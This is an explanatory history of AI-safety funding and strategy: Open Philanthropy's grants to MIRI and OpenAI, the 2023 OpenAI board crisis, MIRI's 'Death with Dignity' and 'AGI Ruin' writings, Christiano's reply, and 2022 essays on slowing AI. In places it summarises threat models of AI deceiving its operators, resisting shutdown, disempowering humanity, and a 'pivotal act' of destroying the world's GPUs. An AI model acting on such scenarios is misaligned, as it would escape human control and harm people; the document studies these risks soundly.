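Ngo concludes that Karnofsky matched the size of each grant to the recipient's conventional prestige. Karnofsky had just admitted that the experts' silence had misled him for eight years, and Ngo thinks he then repeated the mistake. In 2017 Dewey defended the small grants to MIRI partly by arguing that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers, so funding it would attract few of them to the field. Ngo objects that this let people who did not yet take AGI seriously decide which research on it deserved money.

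The larger grant of October 2017 partly supports his view. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly because of a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Machine learning researchers generally regarded the reviewer, who was interested in AI safety, as outstanding. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research as a whole, but one well-regarded supporter was enough to make it think the work might be extremely valuable.

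Still, the sums in the table make MIRI seem to have done worse than it did. Nate Soares had told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising and would put any further money into research prizes. MIRI could not have made good use of $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and gave it another $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

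Personal ties also complicate the comparison. Two of the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers were working at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, which looks like a conflict of interest. But Christiano, one of the two, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

### Was it 3 per cent or 20 per cent?

In Ngo's view, Open Philanthropy set out to make a marginal contribution to OpenAI and became a major donor. Ngo points out that its $30 million grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but more than 20 per cent of the $133 million that, according to TechCrunch, they actually donated.

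The lower total is right. OpenAI's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, show contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018, $33.6 million in 2019 and $2.7 million in 2020. These add up to about $133.2 million, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million is 22.5 per cent of that. OpenAI received another $5 million over the next four years, which lowers the share to 21.7 per cent. OpenAI (2024) gives compatible totals of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), so Open Philanthropy gave almost four-fifths as much as he did.

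OpenAI never actually had the $1 billion. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to provide whatever others did not. Because the $1 billion figure was chosen partly for effect, the grant's 3 per cent share of it is a poor guide to how much OpenAI needed the grant. Open Philanthropy also probably did not think of itself as a marginal donor, since it got a seat on the board. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later compared that seat to those that start-ups normally give their major investors.

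The 22.5 per cent is misleading in a different way, because OpenAI largely stopped relying on donations when it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the next year. If we add Microsoft's first $1 billion to the donations, Open Philanthropy's share drops to 2.6 per cent. That figure is more useful for asking who paid for OpenAI's growth after 2019, though the 22.5 per cent is still better for asking who kept it going before then.

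Neither percentage shows what OpenAI would have done without the grant. In late 2017 Musk withheld his funding during an argument over who would control the company, and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder, covered salaries and running costs. OpenAI was evidently short of money in the year of the grant, but it had another rich backer willing to help.

Moskovitz reviewed messages from the time and discussed them with Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm somewhat sooner, or that its first donors might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without it at "effectively 0%". He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI down, and was very sceptical that it had sped AI up.

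One forum user answered that frontier research is unpredictable, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive result. At those odds, the $103 million that OpenAI received from other donors would give it a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million would raise that to 74 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a grant could speed up a lab that would have survived anyway. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and some smaller milestones. If he is right, OpenAI did not need a breakthrough to raise its next round, and could have replaced the $30 million fairly easily.

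### What OpenAI gained besides money

Moskovitz's defence strengthens a different criticism, which Hoffman (2017) made in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have given up the seat for something else. He thought it wanted the endorsement of a funder known for caring about AI safety. Moskovitz says Altman would have been happy with or without the grant, which is consistent with OpenAI wanting allies more than money.

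Nobody has measured how much this endorsement helped OpenAI. Ngo argues that OpenAI's authority on alignment depended on the respected people who chose to associate with it, and that without them the field could more easily have disowned its approach. That seems plausible, but the grant cannot explain why Amodei and Christiano joined OpenAI, because both already worked there when Open Philanthropy made the grant.

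Ngo also rejects the excuse that OpenAI would have redirected the field anyway. If either of two groups could have caused a harm alone, each can claim it made no difference, but he thinks both are responsible. This is a reasonable view of blame, but it doesn't make the grant's effect on the pace of AI any larger.

In an early 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky discussed whether he regretted the grant. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought other considerations mattered too, and he credited OpenAI with several good things, including some important precedents. According to Clearer Thinking, Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where he works on its policy for managing the risks of more capable models. Moskovitz has held a stake in the company. Both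 men know more than almost anyone about why Open Philanthropy made the grant, but they are judging their own decision and have ties to OpenAI's main rival.

### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, though it was hard to show what difference this made. A forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to positive changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

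Karnofsky left the board over a conflict of interest: Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the same year. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman. They wrote to staff that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. A person familiar with the board's discussions said Altman had played directors off against one another by lying about what others thought. Someone familiar with Altman's side denied that he had tried to manipulate the board, but said he acknowledged being "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed.

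The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. If an ally of Altman's had held Toner's seat, the vote might have been tied. The influence Open Philanthropy gained in 2017 may therefore have been decisive, but it did not last. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

Members of the EA community disagreed about what the mistake was. One thought the original grant still looked defensible, and that the real failure was losing the board seat with little resistance. Another asked why the movement had given Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him, avoided criticising him for years, and then supported a surprise dismissal. The directors formally had the power they needed. But OpenAI had changed from a small nonprofit living on donations in 2017 to a company that, by 2023, depended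 on Microsoft's money and on employees who could quit, and the board controlled neither.

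## April to June 2022: MIRI's leaders say they expect to fail

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that people should instead help humanity "die with dignity". Because it was April Fools' Day, many readers wondered whether he was joking, but he was mostly serious. By then MIRI's leaders had committed to a new line of research, kept it private and largely given up on it.

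### Research behind closed doors

Developers train modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network little by little to improve its answers. It works even if nobody understands what the network is doing. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different foundation for AI that would be as broadly useful but that people could understand from the start. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the idea in general terms and announced that MIRI would keep the details private. Most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep a result internal unless someone specifically decided to release it.

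One reason was the fear of speeding up AI. Soares thought that MIRI should publish a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it turned out to be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer works out an upper and a lower limit for each result. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. However, the theory might instead be like probability theory, which doesn't by itself let anyone build a program that recognises cats, but which the people who developed machine learning relied on heavily. A theory of that kind might indirectly help AI developers years later, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI would find. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a long time.

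He also thought secrecy would help the researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet worked out, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, but to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

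The policy applied differential progress to MIRI's own work, and it shows that by 2018 MIRI's leaders took seriously the possibility that they might speed up AI. But it covered only their research, which few AI developers were using; Soares observed that machine learning researchers weren't "running around using logical induction". Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and the arguments that had alarmed Musk, were more likely to have sped up AI, and no rule about publishing could undo them. Soares listed the wider understanding that AI is dangerous among MIRI's successes. He also didn't want to prevent AGI, and wrote in a note that never building it would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it.

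In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved to different experiments. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year. It held no winter fundraiser, partly because it had no firm plan to present to donors.

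Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders were even less able to judge because, unlike the academics who reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2016, they had no papers to read.

MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about everyone else's approaches too, and in late 2021 MIRI began publishing a series of long, almost unedited conversations in which they argued the matter with other researchers. In one, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky what he would have researchers work on if he were their dictator. He answered "I don't know", and said that the situation looked "incredibly grim". He didn't think hard work alone could fix it. He could only suggest preparing for a "miracle", meaning some fortunate error in his own picture of the world, and trying to die with more dignity in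 the meantime. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) ended the series in March, about four weeks before the April post.

### What Yudkowsky meant by dignity

Yudkowsky's post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", began with his reasons for despair. MIRI had not solved alignment, and he thought Paul Christiano's schemes were far too complicated to work in practice. Chris Olah was a pioneer of interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Yudkowsky thought Olah's work would at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. When the managers asked what they could do about it, nobody would know, and they would carry on because the warning wasn't certain and other labs were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world perhaps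 a year later.

Someone who believes this may well give up. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement of the post, treats it as an answer to that problem. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, rather than whatever has the best chance. Yudkowsky proposed that they instead judge their efforts by how much they improve humanity's log odds of survival.

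The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent moves the odds from 1/99 to 1/49, which adds about 1 bit. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent moves the odds from 1 to 51/49, which adds about 0.06 bits.

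Both improvements let humanity survive in one more world out of every hundred, so the first is not really worth seventeen times as much as the second. The scale is useful because a discouraged person tends to round both 1 and 2 per cent down to zero. Yudkowsky joked about projects that double the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". On the log scale such a project still gains a whole bit, and about 6.6 bits would raise a 1 per cent chance to even odds. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough dignity might therefore mean not dying at all, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

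The log-odds scale also discourages gambling, although Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 per cent, and a daring scheme is equally likely to raise it to 3 per cent or cut it to 0.1 per cent. The average outcome is 1.55 per cent, so someone who cares only about survival should try the scheme. But in log odds, success gains 1.6 bits and failure loses 3.3, an average loss of almost 0.9 bits. That caution makes sense if people overrate their own schemes, and Yudkowsky was sure that they do. He wrote that in a field as unfamiliar as this one, a plan that seems to have a 40 per cent chance of working really has none.

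Yudkowsky next criticized the common argument that, since everyone is dead if a doubtful plan fails, one might as well assume it will work. He answered that people rarely make only one such assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing. He thought any survivors would be people who had faced the situation as it was and were ready when some part of it turned out better than expected.

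Yudkowsky spent much of the rest warning against desperate measures, which might seem allowed to a reader convinced that the world is ending. He compared them to robbing a bank to help the poor, which looks good only to someone who forgets that robberies damage trust and the cause's reputation. He thought lying to keep people calm or to raise money would be just as foolish, since honest people need others to believe them if a real chance ever appears. He said that "my ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure" and that he was fairly safe to be around because he did not expect any extreme act to save the world.

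That reassurance depends on the reader agreeing that no extreme act would work. It does little to restrain someone who accepts the despair but thinks they have found an act that would. Yudkowsky knew that some of his admirers might think this way, but he had decided to speak openly anyway. He wrote that he had spent some time trying not to panic people, and that this hadn't particularly worked either.

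### How much of it was a joke

The post ends with an imaginary conversation in which a reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by finding out what is true. One commenter suspected that the date gave Yudkowsky plausible deniability for extreme claims he had not properly supported, and asked MIRI's management to say what its strategy really was.

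Rob Bensinger, who ran MIRI's communications, explained in a comment endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, with no more exaggeration than usual. He added that MIRI had not adopted "death with dignity" as a strategy, would not require its staff to think in those terms, and had not given up on reducing the danger.

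Bensinger confirmed that the people with the most influence over MIRI's research decisions thought humanity's chances were very low, but he denied that everyone there put them below 5 per cent. In his survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the chance of failure at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Five people are too few to show what MIRI as a whole believed, but three of them evidently saw about a one-in-three chance of things going well.

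According to the *Financial Times*, Soares put the chance of making advanced AI safe at only 5 per cent in 2014. He raised his estimate of humanity's chances into double figures after the Puerto Rico conference of 2015, where he was impressed by the spirit of cooperation and by how well some important people seemed to understand the problem. He later lowered it again, partly because the political situation had got worse and partly because he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. Soares had therefore shared Yudkowsky's hope of cooperation before OpenAI was founded, but the hope seems to have rested partly on a misjudgement of the people involved.

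Several readers asked what they should do if MIRI had no plan and Yudkowsky thought nobody else's would work. Bensinger's own suggestions included trying new approaches to alignment, working through the main disagreements, and building teams that could act quickly if the outlook improved. He conceded that MIRI was overdue to explain its strategy. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research.

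### "A List of Lethalities"

Yudkowsky gave his reasons at length in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which has 43 numbered points. He said he would settle for a powerful AI that did one enormously useful job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible. He guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

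Yudkowsky's central worry was that humanity has to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers therefore have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and hope that what they taught it still holds once it is strong. Yudkowsky expected that it would not, and his main evidence was evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only to pass on their genes, but once they became intelligent enough, they went to the Moon and invented contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes.

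He also thought that careful people holding back would not be enough. He estimated that within two years of the leading group being able to destroy the world, five other groups would be able to do it too. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He said he was not advocating this, only showing how powerful the AI would have to be. He thought an agreement among the major labs would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

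The final points are about the people working on the problem. Yudkowsky wrote that AI safety was "not making real progress" and could not have recognised progress if it had happened. He blamed this on researchers choosing problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thought funders could not tell this work from real progress, so he expected another billion dollars to produce mostly noise. He did not think paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each would help, because they would not know where the real difficulties were. He also wrote that there was no plan, and that he had tried to find people who could replace him before his health got worse, but after 21 years he was still writing the list himself.

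MIRI may not have been any better at recognising progress. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the new project expected it to die soon. At the end of 2019 MIRI still felt it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later its leaders had lost hope. They deserve credit for saying so, which few organisations do, but they had not judged their own work reliably, and they had made it difficult for anyone else to correct them.

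Nobody else had written such a list, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that nobody else could. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum explained part of the silence differently. This reader had avoided discussing pivotal acts for fear of giving dangerous people ideas, and had assumed that better qualified people were thinking about them in private. Another commenter thought such caution had done more harm than good. MIRI's secrecy policy may have encouraged people to assume that somebody was working on the hard part.

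### Failing to help and doing harm

Yudkowsky admitted failure in both pieces. In April he wrote, "MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't." In June he wrote that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let people shut it down. He also admitted to failing personally, writing of the admirers who might react badly to his pessimism, "I failed to teach them whatever it is I know."

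Yudkowsky expected MIRI to fail, but he did not write in either piece that MIRI, or he himself, had brought AGI closer. The closest he came was saying that he would have warned those admirers not to try to learn what he knew, if he had known better. That regret was about how they might behave, not about the pace of AI. When he weighed up MIRI's record, he firmly defended the effort. He asked whether MIRI's staff were sad to have tried and answered no, because somebody needed to try. He concluded, "But better MIRI's effort than nothing."

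The omission is most noticeable in the April post when Yudkowsky describes DeepMind as the company most likely to destroy the world, without mentioning that he had introduced its founders to one of their first investors. Only about six months earlier, he had judged the people who launched OpenAI by their share of the harm. Under his new way of keeping score, his own career could also be judged like this. If an action can earn bits by improving humanity's odds, then an action that shortened the time available for alignment research should lose some. He asked readers to imagine a world in which Chris Olah had never existed, but he considered only what MIRI had tried to achieve, and not its side effects.

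He may have left this out because he was writing about what to do next and why alignment is hard, not about the history of AI companies, and the omission is not a denial. He may also have thought the effect was small. If Facebook would destroy the world a year after DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, no single lab changes the date much, and helping one get started in 2010 might not have mattered much either. But that reasoning would also weaken his case against OpenAI's founders.

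### Despair, and playing to your outs

Yudkowsky's post drew more than 500 comments, many of them about morale. One of the most popular replies rejected the post's attitude with an obscenity, saying that trying to die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up. Another reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked MIRI for guidance on mental health. The post motivated some other readers. One said it had finally convinced them that the experts had no solution, so they should work on alignment themselves. Bensinger liked both the post and the defiant reply, and advised people to use whichever attitude worked for them.

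In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the LessWrong user landfish tried to keep Yudkowsky's reasoning without the gloom by borrowing an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as if one will come, rather than try to limit the damage. Landfish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but thought that "dying with dignity" made people think of terminally ill patients who have accepted death. A leading alignment researcher had told landfish that it hurt their motivation to hear Yudkowsky constantly say that every plan would fail.

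Commenters replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a person who fixes on one hope may ruin others without noticing. One expected that a hundred people playing to their outs with no common leadership would work at cross purposes. Another pointed out that it is much easier to find a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Landfish agreed that this concern was legitimate, but answered that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He gave the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, though the cult did kill people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

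One commenter gave the best defence of Yudkowsky's wording. When every plan seems hopeless, people can't compare plans by their odds of success, but they may still have a feeling for which is more dignified, and choose well by following it. The commenter said this argument depended on whether that feeling tracks the odds of survival.

Richard Ngo, who had debated with Yudkowsky in the 2021 conversations, complained in his 2026 history that the April post neglected adversarial behaviour. The managers in Yudkowsky's story are careless and under pressure, but are not trying to outwit anybody. Adversaries would make it much harder to score actions in bits, because an action's value then depends on how they respond. A public warning that seems to gain a bit might lose two if it persuades an ambitious founder that AGI is near and worth having. MIRI had already faced this difficulty, and had kept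 its research private because it feared what others would do with it.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the June list within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He first listed 19 points of agreement, including that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that this might happen abruptly, and that many alignment projects made no progress on the main difficulties. He also accepted the April post's practical advice, writing that people who think things look doomed should try to raise the log odds of success and not bet on one particular way alignment might be easy. He disagreed mostly about how much humanity can learn beforehand.

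He accepted that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he thought people could learn useful things before it. Researchers can study weaker systems that misbehave, and set standards for interpretability that they don't yet meet. To him, the danger was that nothing forces a company to do this work before it builds AGI, because it can sell useful products without having solved alignment. He therefore thought failure was more likely to come from institutions than from the science.

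He also expected AI to improve more gradually. Long before any system could defeat humanity with an astonishing new technology, he thought, others would be doing slightly less impressive things, including helping with alignment research. This was partly why he found the idea of a pivotal act misguided, since safe AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways. He also thought governments would rightly see a lab that planned to impose its will on the world as a threat to their existence.

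Christiano was especially critical of treating MIRI's own failure as evidence that alignment is hard. He thought Yudkowsky judged the difficulty largely by his own experience of working on the problem. Christiano argued that society had put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that ordinary research fields solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts being shut down was therefore "not much evidence" that nobody could find one. This objection is strong, and Soares's 2020 statement supports it, since he had been unsure whether to blame the subject or MIRI. But it does not show that alignment is easy, and Christiano himself concluded that nobody yet knew how hard it was.

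Christiano added that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people more like Christiano. Readers were still arguing about this when *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* appeared on LessWrong. One commenter recalled that, around 2018, they had found it completely implausible that a seed AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed, and said that deferring to MIRI's writings would have led to bad predictions. Another replied that Yudkowsky had openly been undecided about the speed as early as 2008. A third thought Christiano was only slightly ahead. Christiano had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and now gave only a 40 per cent chance to the slow course he had once favoured, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

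The readers also disagreed about what the intervening years of AI progress had shown. The essay argued that developers only had to carry alignment from each model to the slightly better one after it. They never had to make the great leap that Yudkowsky feared, in which the methods they had used on GPT-3 would have to work on GPT-5.4. One commenter objected that this works only if no model does something drastic before its developers update their defences. Another read Anthropic's risk reports as showing that the company's grounds for confidence in its models were getting weaker as the models improved.

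## 2022: essays on why the community did not oppose AI labs

Yudkowsky despaired in April 2022 but did not suggest that anybody try to stop DeepMind, and some readers noticed. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a post from about the same time, observed that MIRI could have kept working on alignment, where its skills lay, while advising everyone else to try something different, but MIRI had not given that advice.

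Earlier critics had mostly complained about actions taken by people worried about AI, such as funding OpenAI. Three essays from 2022 discussed why these people had not opposed the AI labs. If they could have slowed the labs but never tried, that inaction belongs in an account of their effect on the pace of AI. Its effect is even harder to measure than that of a grant, because nobody knows what a campaign against the labs would have achieved.

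### Treating AI like the Iranian bomb

Within about a week of Yudkowsky's post, the LessWrong user lc published "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like". It opened with Israel's efforts to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. In lc's telling, Israeli planners fear that Iran would use one and doubt that they could shoot down every missile, so besides building missile defences, they press for sanctions, sabotage Iranian facilities and try to get nuclear scientists to defect. Hearing that Iran will get the bomb eventually would not sway them, lc wrote, because each day of delay is another day Israelis stay alive, and Iran might never get the bomb, or not in the lifetime of anyone now living in Israel.

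Many LessWrong readers thought that AGI, whoever built it, would be worse than an Iranian nuclear bomb, and some also thought that alignment research had almost no chance of succeeding. lc's reasoning implied that these readers should have been the most eager to persuade top AI researchers to stop, but lc found the idea "quasi-taboo". People who had devoted their lives to preventing a catastrophe spent hardly any time on outreach to DeepMind's staff or on nonviolent resistance to the company. lc thought they had confined themselves to a "minigame" by treating a mathematical theory of agents as the goal, rather than preventing or delaying the catastrophe.

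lc guessed that people avoided the subject because they considered such efforts infeasible or too risky, and described one attempt to show that they were neither. EleutherAI was a nonprofit collective that built large language models and released them for anyone to use. lc joined its chat server and found, to some surprise, that many members shared the rationalists' fears and traded rationalist jokes. lc then argued politely for about an hour with a researcher there, Leo Gao, and a couple of others. Some members admitted that publishing a particular technique had been a mistake, and some that they had a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing cool things. Shortly afterwards the group began trying to use its models for alignment research, as it had already hinted it would. lc did not know whether the conversation had made any lasting difference, but wanted somebody to found an organisation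 that would hold many more of them, find out which arguments worked and help researchers look for other careers.

One conversation with an unusually sympathetic group is weak evidence. As a commenter warned, most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's beliefs, and lc accepted that those researchers would need a different approach. Another commenter objected to the comparison with Iran, because Iran has one nuclear programme and a limited number of engineers, whereas AI labs can hire from a huge pool of people in neighbouring fields. lc replied that only a few organisations were making real progress towards AGI, and that they depended more on new ideas than on computing power. But lc also said that delaying tactics would probably stop working once everybody knew that somebody could build AGI for one to ten billion dollars.

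Nobody knows what AGI will cost, but investors have since acted as if money could buy it. In *What just happened?*, part of his 2026 history, Richard Ngo notes that five technology companies' capital budgets now exceed global investment in oil and gas production. If lc was right about the limit, anyone who wanted to try persuasion had to do it early.

Readers argued at least as much about the taboo as about the plan. In the top comment, a reader warned that blaming researchers for hastening the apocalypse would only make them unwilling to hear better arguments later, and said that people should treat them as future allies. Another reader saw this advice as an example of the norm that lc had described. A third felt an inhibition that was hard to put into words, and compared it to being asked by a shop clerk, early in the pandemic, about buying so many canned goods. Others had discussed the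 idea for years without any such feeling. lc withdrew the word "taboo" but still reported "a lot of weird resistance". The post eventually received nearly 650 points from readers' votes, so many readers at least approved of the subject once someone else had raised it. One commenter wondered whether there had ever been a real consensus against the idea, or whether people had only guessed at what others thought.

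A reader who had opposed lc's idea for years gave the clearest account of the reluctance. The reader had reasoned that governments struggled to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists almost all agreed about the harm. AI would be harder to limit, because the recognised experts on its long-term effects were the people building it, as if the only authorities on the climate were oil company engineers. The reader had therefore thought it sensible to win over the industry, which meant not calling for bans. The reader had since changed sides, after coming to expect AGI around 2030 instead of 2040 and to doubt that a ban would get easier as AGI approached.

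### Scott Alexander and the alliance with the labs

Scott Alexander used the same comparison in August 2022 in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", a post on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten. The title was the question that readers of his AI safety posts asked him most. In the opening section, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one happy community, whose members go to the same parties and would not be shocked if Greta Thunberg got bored of protesting and became a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this, with two of its biggest research teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies doing most to advance AI.

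The obvious alternative was to imitate environmental activists. People could stop being excited when a friend took a job in capabilities research. They could also campaign for regulation, even clumsy regulation, since burdensome rules had held back genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States. Alexander ruled out anything violent or illegal, then explained why most of the movement was not imitating the activists.

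Alexander began with the labs' history, writing that people who worried about AI had founded the best ones. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Hassabis had talked of pausing near the end of development so that the world's best mathematicians could check the system. Anthropic had raised $580 million, which Alexander said came mostly from rationalists and effective altruists who believed its promises about safety. He still did not understand what OpenAI's founders had been thinking.

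Alexander thought it was awkward to oppose the leading labs because a campaign of shame would hurt the companies most capable of feeling shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders relented or their staff quit, the lead would pass to companies like Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". Alexander asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-finished safety measures existed by then, even at some sacrifice. He added that he had made up the dates, and that if the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research.

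The argument therefore depends on how long the other companies would take to catch up, and that time is not fixed. They learn from what the leaders publish and sell, as they did from GPT-3. If the leaders stopped, the others would lose some of that help and take longer, so the downside of stopping may be smaller than the example suggests.

Regulation could bind every American company at once, and Alexander was more open to it. He imagined alignment researchers in a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives who distrust technology. He also considered rules that would let only three large companies work on AGI and make them do it slowly. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated that idea, but he would accept it if necessary. The biggest obstacle was China, which American rules do not reach, and he added a third choice to his question, superintelligence built in China in 2048.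 When he told people who work on AI policy that an agreement with China sounded very hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

Alexander saw the relationship between safety researchers and labs as an alliance that benefited the safety side. He said the companies paid for safety teams that did good work, gave them access to the newest models, and were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or friendly, but if the safety side turned against the companies, they might come to see safety people as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He described the case for doing so as "pretty slim, actually".

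He himself recommended keeping the alliance. He was reporting other people's views when he called a race "the AI policy people's big fear", and he was undecided about regulation and about China. He was also dissatisfied with the alliance's result, because when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it or that it might be secret.

His assessment of the alliance leaves out what the labs gained from it. Safety researchers brought them skilled work and a reputation for responsibility, which help a company recruit and raise money. If those benefits made the labs faster, the alliance did harm that he did not count. He also described ending the alliance as a betrayal, but it is not obvious that a researcher who believes a friend's project may kill everyone has promised to keep quiet about it.

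### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, had spent months collecting reasons not to slow AI down, including Alexander's. She answered them in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Grace opened with a caricature of the community's history. In it, some people announce that they will save the world by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for a decade and a half, and give up. When others ask whether somebody should try to stop the dangerous kind of AI instead, the first group answers that coordinating so many people would be delusional. Her point was that the community met the enormous difficulties of alignment research with enthusiasm but treated the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason not to think about it. If Yudkowsky had brought the same "can't do attitude" to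 alignment in 2005, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

She thought the natural first guess about whether to slow AI was "a strong 'probably'", and that the idea needed a decent amount of thought before anyone dismissed it. She counted three things as slowing down: reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier research to safer research, and stopping some kinds of work until researchers were confident it was safe. She acknowledged that the community already discussed differential progress and advised people not to speed AI up, but she saw no serious attention to slowing it down directly and soon.

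One reason for the neglect, she suspected, was that people pictured either terrorism or a utopian world agreement. She listed milder measures:

- declining to work on AI progress or to fund it, and persuading others to decline;
- negotiating with developers, paying them to stop or criticising them publicly;
- helping worried researchers to refuse dangerous work together;
- agreeing in advance when labs should pause, as biologists did for genetic engineering at their Asilomar conference;
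- restricting the supply of AI chips;
- publishing less of the research that helps other labs.

The last of these has a precedent from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilárd and others sought to keep discoveries from Germany. They arranged for scientists to send papers to journals, which recorded who had been first but delayed publication.

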